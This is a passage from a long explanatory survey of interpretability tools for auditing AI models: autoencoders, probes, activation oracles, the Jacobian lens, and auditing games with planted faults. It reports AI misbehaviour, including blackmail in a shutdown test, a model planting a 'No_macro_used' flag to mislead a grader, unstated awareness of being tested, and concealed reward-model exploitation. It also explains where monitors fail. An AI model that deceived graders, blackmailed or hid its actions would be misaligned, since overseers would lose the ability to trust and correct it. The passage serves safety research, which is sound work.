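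Interventions can mislead too. A large enough change may force an answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Changing some features has little effect, however active they are. A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model.

Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries to show this for GPT-2, a small older model, by replacing the attention calculations with transcoders as well.

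Each graph also covers only one prompt. To learn what a model does with every prompt, researchers would have to read the connections between features directly from the weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this could be hard even with a perfect list of features. Because the features' directions overlap, the weights contain connections between unrelated features. In the two-neuron example, A and B overlap by −½ even if no text ever mentions both.

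In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. An examiner who found a strong connection from "password" to "send email" in the coding agent would not know whether it was part of a mechanism or an accident of how the features are packed together. Turner and colleagues study how to tell these apart in a one-layer transformer by measuring how much each connection affects the output and whether it helps or hurts.

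### What the coverage figures count

Researchers have published several numbers that look like measures of how much of a model they understand, but none of them measures how much of the model's behaviour anyone could certify.

The estimate that researchers have found about 3% of a model's concepts is rough. It compares Amodei's figure of over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet with a guess that even a small model has perhaps a billion concepts. The feature count also depends on the length of the autoencoder's list, which researchers choose before training. The longest list for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, but according to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, about 65% of them were "dead", meaning they never activated on a large sample of text. That leaves about 12 million in use, all from a single layer in the middle of the model.

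Anthropic reported in 2025 that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried. The researchers chose the prompts themselves and judged which insights were satisfying. Even in the successful cases, they wrote, they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The model isn't necessarily doing anything dangerous on the prompts they couldn't explain, but they may have pruned a harmful step from the graph of a prompt they did explain.

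Reconstruction error is more objective. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the rebuilt activations were missing up to 35%. To find out how much the missing part matters, researchers can insert the rebuilt activations into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. They often report this as the percentage of loss recovered. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 when researchers set the activations to zero, and 2.4 with the rebuilt activations. The autoencoder has then recovered 95% of the loss, although the model's loss is still 20% higher than normal.

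Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that such percentages hide a serious failure. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, basically agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the point was true but noted that converting to computing power is difficult. Newer autoencoders may do better, but an average doesn't show what the missing part contains, which matters most for a scanner. If an autoencoder reproduced 99% of the coding agent's activations, the circuit that leaks passwords could still be in the remaining 1%.

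Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee clear features either. Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that sparse autoencoders consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity, even when they reproduce the activations closely. He suggests that networks store information about both the features and how they combine, and that autoencoders are designed to find only the features.

### Two laboratories change their aims

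Nanda's team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025) reports the team's attempt to use them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request not seen in training. The researchers had hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful features would ignore irrelevant details and so handle unfamiliar requests better. But it did distinctly worse on those requests than a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

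In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that their team would move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems that matter for the safe development of AI, and would check its progress on measurable tasks. One such task is to find a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Another is to predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The paper recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

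One commenter on the post objected that this sort of reasoning steers people away from important science, because nobody can foresee what a major discovery will be good for. Newton could hardly have predicted how understanding mechanics would change the world. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also defends the goal of full understanding. It suggests that rigorous work on small models might reveal recurring patterns that make larger ones easier to study, and describes Anthropic's circuit tracing as giving up some rigour to work on frontier models.

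Anthropic has since changed direction as well. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term attempt to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that models are increasingly able to reason without writing their reasoning down. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why.

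DeepMind's change followed disappointing tests, while these two reasons are mainly about urgency. Neither shows that full understanding is impossible. Anthropic hasn't dropped sparse autoencoders, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls them a valuable tool and introduces a new version. Amodei's goal for 2027, to detect most model problems reliably, may not require the complete account of a network that a mechanism certificate needs, and neither team now treats such an account as its main goal.

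### Are single neurons readable after all?

Some recent evidence suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that neurons looked messy mainly because of poor tools and badly designed networks. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped establish the older view.

A famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata also retrained the network with newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same. He found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, whereas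 he and his colleagues had found almost none in the original.

Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to more than one thing, but he thinks the things are usually related. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this *recursive generalization*. If he is right, researchers can often work out why a neuron's responses belong together, whereas under superposition the combination would be arbitrary.

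In many current language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs can have different meanings, so he counts each sign, or *pole*, separately. His main estimate, from preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He warns that these numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is regarded as a single thing.

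In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. That figure is not directly comparable with the 90%, which was measured on a different model, with different tools and in a different unit. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds just one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

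Nanda thinks Cammarata counts too generously. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also provides some evidence against Cammarata's view. It reports that sparse autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons in the network's early layers into clearer parts and revealed curve detectors that nobody had noticed among the individual neurons.

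Cammarata and his colleagues followed the essay with more formal tests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. Given the descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text will usually be about something else. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that they considered possible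 to undo. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the finding about weak activations on 23 open models. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, the test measured how many neurons each model needed for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has many more neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If researchers could not explain 3% of these, more than 8,000 unexplained neurons would be at work on every token. The study has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

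For a scanner, it also matters whether readable neurons are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons that detect harmful text, without having to train a new tool. These neurons generally detected it better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing a model's behaviour through its neurons worked about as well as established methods. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that neurons are much more readable than researchers believed in 2023, although most of it comes from people who support the idea. Readable neurons make the parts of a network easier to find, but they do not yet explain how hundreds of thousands of those parts act together.

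### From the parts to the whole

Nanda's other objection, which Hindustan Times reports, concerns this last step. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. The example illustrates that the effect of a combination may not be obvious from the meaning of its parts. Even 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and a plan may involve many more than two.

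Patel made much the same point in 2023 with the example of economists who each study restaurants, tourism or bakeries. The evidence so far favours Patel on prediction. The Dallas graph explains an answer the model had already given. None of the work on features, circuits or neurons has used a list of a large model's parts to correctly predict its behaviour across new kinds of situation. Amodei himself, in his 2025 essay, named economies among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

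Amodei replied that he only wanted to check broad features, such as a mismatch between a model's plans and how it presents itself. Economists similarly watch a few indicators, such as unemployment and interest rates, instead of adding up reports on individual bakeries. The recent work at both laboratories is closer to this than to a full inventory of parts. But economists trust an indicator because they can compare its past values with dozens of recessions. Interpretability researchers know of very few misaligned models, so they have little to check a broad indicator against. Amodei's more modest hope may still prove right, but only if such indicators give correct readings on models with known faults.

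## Reading what a model represents while it works

Researchers can try to find out what a network is representing at a given moment without being able to explain the whole network. The company would want to know if the coding agent represents its report to the manager as false while writing it, even if nobody can trace the circuit involved. The tools range from a one-line formula to a second language model that describes the first one's activations in English.

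### Probes

A probe takes the list of activations *h* at one point in the network and calculates a score,

s = v · h + b,

where *v* holds one number for each activation and *b* is a constant. A score above zero means that the concept is probably present. To train a probe for deception, researchers collect honest and deceptive answers, record the model's activations on each, and look for the *v* and *b* that best separate the two groups.

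One simple method takes the difference between the groups' averages. Suppose a network has only two activations, which average (3, 1) on deceptive answers and (1, 1) on honest ones. The difference gives v = (2, 0), and b = −4 puts the threshold halfway between the groups. A new answer with activations (2.5, 7) scores 2 × 2.5 − 4 = 1, so the probe flags it. The calculation takes so little compute that a developer can run it on every token.

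A probe detects whatever distinguished its training examples, which may not be deception in general. If all the deceptive examples were lies told in role-play, *v* may point towards role-play. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports tests of 2,000 linear probes for deception. It measures them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception together raised the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108.

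The researchers made the second choice after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that developers could get close to it if they knew in advance which kind of deception to expect, but an examiner searching for unforeseen deception doesn't know that. The design of the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance and mattered far more than the training data or the choice of layer.

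AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms a probe would raise in use. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and the coding agent is deceptive on one ticket in 10,000. Over 100,000 tickets, the probe will catch nine or ten of the ten deceptive answers but flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. The company could still use the probe as a first filter and send the flagged tickets to a slower check.

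### Models that answer questions about activations

Each probe covers one concept, chosen in advance. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) studies a more flexible tool, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English. These "activation oracles" differ from the oracle in Amodei's proposal because they can be wrong, and they describe only the activations they are given, not what a model will do in every situation.

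Researchers train an activation oracle on cases where they know the answer. For example, they instruct a model to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and train the oracle to answer from those activations how the model is engaging the user. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the oracle to do classification tasks and to predict the text around the activations, and found that more varied training gave better results. In one demonstration, the model under study had learnt to make users guess the word "tree" without ever saying it. The oracle identified both the aim of the game and the word.

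If a user mentions living in Lyon, an activation oracle might recover that sentence from the activations and correctly infer that the user is probably French, even if the model under study never drew that conclusion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and notes that it makes the oracles hard to evaluate. The paper proposes improving the training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions, but it says the largest gains will probably come from a better training task, which nobody has found yet.

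In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report further problems with activation oracles they trained themselves. In one test, some oracles trained on two or three million passages tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question. Simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10%. When the researchers asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers think their minimal training method probably made these faults worse.

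A question can also suggest its own answer. If researchers ask whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" because the question mentions "Russian." The oracle's training requires known answers, so it cannot directly cover the thoughts that researchers most want to discover.

### Turning activations into prose

The main tool in the same paper, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation without being given a question. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses the activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is English text.

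It has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The *verbalizer* takes an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and calculates a new activation, AR(z). Training tries to make the average error as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised learning, with the description as the input and *h* as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions, and training favours the ones that let the reconstructor get closest to *h*.

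The researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this initial training and 60–80% by the end of training.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because the reconstructor can use any text that carries the right information, even if the text is false. The two parts could develop a private code in which "a recipe for soup" stands for an intention to deceive. Reconstruction would be excellent, but the description would mislead a human reader. In early experiments without the practice summaries, some runs did degenerate into garbled text while the reconstruction score rose.

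Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information was probably not hidden in the exact wording. These tests would miss a code in which one topic stood for another, but a wholesale code like that is unlikely because the descriptions usually match the themes of the text.

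A more ordinary problem is that the descriptions contain false statements. For a prompt containing the first line of a rhyme about a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean history, another named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Training may penalize a false claim only slightly if the reconstructor learns to ignore it. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones damaged reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

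Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers found both patterns by checking claims about the text. Nobody can check claims about a model's unspoken reasoning in the same way, so the error rate for those claims is unknown. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could infer something that the activation doesn't contain.

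The researchers therefore use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then test them by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In one case the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

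The researchers could also test a description by editing it. In the rhyme about the carrot, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences.

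Generating a description of hundreds of tokens for each activation takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and agents routinely produce longer transcripts.

### What Claude Opus 4.6 left unsaid

The researchers used natural language autoencoders to measure how often Opus 4.6 represented that it was being tested without stating this in its output. They used transcripts from seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. From each transcript, they picked 50 of the model's response tokens at random and generated descriptions of the activations at those tokens. Another model then classified whether each description referred to a test, and its classifications matched human judgments on 97% of 186 descriptions. The researchers counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at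 least one of its 50 descriptions was classified as referring to a test.

By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its written output. Written awareness exceeded 5% on only one test, in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the individual rates:

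| Transcripts | Measured awareness |
|---|---|
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real claude.ai conversations | under 1% |

The 5% line comes from 50 real coding sessions inside Anthropic, two of which counted as aware. Both were conversations about designing tests. With so few sessions, the true rate for this kind of work could be from about 0.5% to 14%. Taking 50 tokens per transcript also magnifies small errors. If each description had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false positive, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. Rates of 16% and 26% are well above this, but a rate just above 5% is weak evidence.

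Since nobody can observe what the model represented, the researchers checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. During six of the tests, they added activations associated with being tested, and measured awareness rose on all six. It fell on all six when they subtracted those activations. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real use, for example by turning a chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

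These checks are good evidence that the readings track something related to test awareness, but the percentages aren't literal. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model was 20% sure it was in a test, or that it was aware in a fifth of cases, because sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would give a higher rate. The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had openly written, because most of the 50 tokens came from other parts of a long response. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it.

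A developer could instead ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question might lead the model to a conclusion it had not reached at the time, and that a deceptive model might lie. They think the verbalizer might report honestly even when the model would lie, because its training rewards complete descriptions, but they have not shown this for a model that deceives strategically.

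A model's awareness of being graded can be more troubling than its awareness of being tested. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a programming task that forbade them. It also added a variable called "No_macro_used" to its code and set it to "True". The model wrote nothing about a grader, but according to the descriptions of its activations, the variable was a way to mislead a grader.

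### Words that a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a method designed to find concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. The lens is based on how a small change in an activation would affect what the model writes, at that point or later. It does not require a second language model.

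For a given prompt, a table called the Jacobian records how quickly each number in the final layer changes as each number in an earlier layer ℓ changes. The researchers average these tables over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where *t* is the position of the activation in the text and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then apply the network's own last step, a table W_U that converts final activations into a score for every token:

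scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns them into proportions that add up to one. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Averaging over prompts separates a concept from its use in a particular prompt. In a question about state capitals, activations for Texas may push the model towards "Austin". Averaged across a thousand unrelated prompts, that effect should mostly disappear and leave a tendency to say "Texas".

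The lens can reveal reasoning that does not appear in the text. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the top tokens in successive layers included "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven".

The researchers also changed the activations to check whether the model was using these concepts. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the readout before the model answers "8". When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

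They then tested whether the part of an activation the lens can express matters more than the rest. For 90 such questions, they built a probe for the middle step from differences between average activations, then split it into the part the lens can express and the remainder. The expressible part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they also stopped the remainder from influencing the expressible part in later layers.

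This is fairly strong evidence that the lens shows concepts that some kinds of reasoning depend on, though many other kinds of processing don't depend on them. For example, a model continuing a passage with short lines has to keep track of line length to break each line in the right place. In the researchers' test, the model did this well, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The model had already been using the information, but the lens showed it only when the model had to report it or calculate with it.

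Anthropic's plain-language summary likewise notes that fluent speech and the recall of simple facts do not need the representations that the lens reads. Those representations never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. The standard lens reads only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens would reveal all misaligned reasoning. If training had made leaking passwords as routine for the coding agent as breaking lines, the lens might show nothing unusual.

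The researchers' most important experiment for a scanner used the blackmail test. While Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the readout included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". They removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" from the activations and ran the test again. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

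Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that behavioural tests alone cannot show how a model would act without the cues that give a test away. Removing the model's representation of those cues gives some evidence about this, but it doesn't measure how often the model would resort to blackmail in real use, because the altered network may differ from the original in other ways. The result is also partly reassuring, because the model still refused in most of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

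### Why a clean reading is not a certificate

Suppose the coding agent sends the server password to a stranger whenever a ticket contains a certain phrase, and otherwise works normally. On a ticket without the phrase, its activations need not represent the stranger or the leak at all. The tendency to leak is stored in the weights, and it affects the activations only when a ticket contains the phrase. Even a perfect tool for reading activations would correctly report nothing wrong on every other ticket.

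Each reading covers one ticket, not the whole set that a universal certificate covers, so a million clean readings have the same statistical limits as a million clean trials. However, a reading may reveal a suspicious representation even on a ticket where the agent behaves well. It therefore gives the examiner more chances to notice a fault than a trial does, but only if the fault leaves some trace on the tickets examined.

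Real readers also miss things. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance that the agent is hiding something on a particular ticket, and that its tool detects hidden thoughts 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean reading, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3%.

The reading is useful, but it does not reduce the chance to zero. Repeating it with the same tool may hardly help, because a tool that cannot express a concept will probably miss it again. Nobody knows what figure should replace 70% for the thoughts of a real misaligned model.

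What researchers find also depends on which layer they take the activations from. Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned this scoring system, but descriptions from two-thirds of the way through did not. Some information may not be expressible in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a planted trigger that it cannot describe, even though tools that analyse activations directly can detect it.

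### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

In 2025, Neel Nanda argued that current research was unlikely to make interpretability a highly reliable way to find deceptive AI. He had once believed the opposite, because a clever deceiver can tell its examiners whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Many researchers still find this argument persuasive. Amodei had expressed related hopes in his essay that year, including that developers who could look inside models might systematically block all jailbreaks. Nanda accepted that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he thought interpretability had equally deep ones.

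Nanda's central objection was that it is hard to show a model contains no deceptive circuit. Researchers might find one and show what it does, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, and he saw no obvious point at which they would have understood enough. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special rules alongside their cleaner structure. He guessed that deception would be in the cleaner part, but he wasn't sure. Researchers lack an independent record of what a network is doing, so they can't easily measure their progress, and an advanced model might learn to organise its computations so that the tools fail.

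Nanda used "high reliability" to mean about a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He did not expect any other method to achieve this with superintelligent systems, and he declined to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He recommended combining several imperfect defences. Probes that need little compute could run first, followed by slower checks when a probe flags a problem. Two checks that each miss 10% of cases will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same cases. An inaccurate white-box tool can therefore be worth adding if it fails on different cases from the black-box ones. Nanda also suggested altering activations so that a model would not treat a test as a test, which Gurnee and colleagues later did in the blackmail experiment.

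Some people who replied to Nanda thought he was still too optimistic about the alternatives. One agreed with most of his argument but doubted that reading a model's chain of thought would work on the systems that matter most, because they might reason in a form people cannot read. Another argued, in line with Santos-Grueiro's theorem, that internal evidence is sometimes necessary, not just helpful. This reply weakens the case for behavioural tests, but it doesn't answer Nanda's objection, since a method can be necessary and still unreliable.

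Others suggested ways around incomplete understanding. One proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Nanda doubted that researchers would understand that much. He also replied that the part they thought they understood might still contain things nobody had noticed, for example in the exact strengths of features whose labels were slightly wrong. Another reply cited linear probes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which seemed to detect strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar material in new generations of models.

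According to the most hopeful reply, a nearly aligned model would either help its developers make its successors more aligned or pretend to help while protecting its own aims. To tell which was happening, developers would only need to know whether the amount of deception was high and rising from one generation to the next or low and falling, which is a lower target than a full inventory of the model.

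The argument assumes only these two outcomes, but a model could also do serious harm without deceiving anyone. Still, the target is closer to what the new tools can do, since a trend can be visible even when individual readings are often wrong. It requires readings that can be compared between models, and the awareness rates for Opus 4.6 can't yet be compared that way. Each model needs its own autoencoder, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate absolute levels. If the next model had a lower rate, developers could not tell from that figure alone whether the model was less aware of being tested or its autoencoder was worse at detecting awareness.

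## Testing the scanner on models with known faults

A clean scan is more reassuring if the scanner rarely misses faults. Researchers can measure how often it misses them only on models whose faults they already know. They therefore train a fault into a model, give the model to examiners without saying what is wrong, and count how often the examiners find the fault. Hubinger recommended this kind of auditing game in 2022. The faulty models are called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

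### Hits, misses and false passes

Suppose the company makes 100 copies of its coding agent, trains 20 of them to leak the server password, and gives all 100 to examiners who don't know which are which. The examiners flag 15 of the faulty copies (*hits*) and fail to flag the other five (*misses*). They also flag eight of the 80 sound copies (*false alarms*), so the false-alarm rate is 8 in 80, or 10%. A *false pass* is a faulty copy that the examiners approve. If a scanner can answer "unknown", a miss is not always a false pass. If the examiners approve three of the five missed copies and reach no verdict on the other two, the false-pass rate is 3 in 20, or 15%.

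The false-pass and false-alarm rates both matter, because examiners could avoid every false pass by flagging every model. In many games, however, the examiners receive a single model, know that it has a fault, and have to work out what the fault is. These games can measure hits and misses but not false alarms, because they include no sound models.

### The invented Oxford paper

The exercise that encouraged Amodei in 2025 was probably the one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published that year by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Their model exploited weaknesses in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same fault, describe how it was planted. The model was first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases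 that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the hidden objective. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. The interpretability tools worked by helping examiners trace the model's odd habits back to the documents that produced them. Searching the data is a legitimate way to find a fault, but it might miss a natural one, which could come from very rare examples or from no particular examples.

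Human examiners can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers have built AI agents that can play it repeatedly. A 2025 post, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reports that one agent won the same game in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Another agent builds tests for a behaviour that researchers name in advance. It distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but examiners probably do much better when they know what to look for.

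Sparse autoencoders helped the first agent only if their training text included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that such an autoencoder may mainly be a complicated way of searching the training data.

### Finding the objective without the data

Researchers tested whether natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, could do better after training on generic text alone. The examiner was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original game. To win, the agent had to do more than list the model's odd habits. It had to establish that the model knew these habits exploited documented biases of reward models. In a typical winning run, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found the habit described there as a known bias of reward models.

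Anthropic reports that agents with this tool and no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Without the tool, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea that connected the habits. The natural language descriptions revealed that idea, though they didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

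The researchers knew which layer to read because earlier work had located the relevant feature. Examiners of an unknown fault would lack this advantage. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This seems reasonable, since they adjusted the grader until its results matched two researchers' judgements of 22 reports. But the new rates are not comparable with the earlier 13%, which came from a different examiner.

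Searching the data could still work better than reading activations. Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the fault to come from later stages and mostly searched there.

A rise from under 3% to 12–15% is progress, but the examiner still misses the objective in at least 85% of runs. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its coding agent has a hidden objective. If an examiner with a 15% hit rate and no false alarms finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 9%. A hit is far more useful because it gives the company a specific claim about the agent to check by other means.

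*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes newer versions of the tool that use activations from several layers and positions and make fewer false claims. The researchers tested whether the descriptions reveal knowledge the model has not stated, and whether they show that a hint misled the model or that it made something up without saying so. The new versions did better, but with long training some scores rose and then fell. Developers therefore can't assume that more training makes the tool better at auditing.

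### Twelve tools on 56 models

All of these results concern one planted objective. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 different behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation, while others, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain circumstances. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

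The examiner was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on every model.

| Extra tool | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
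| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
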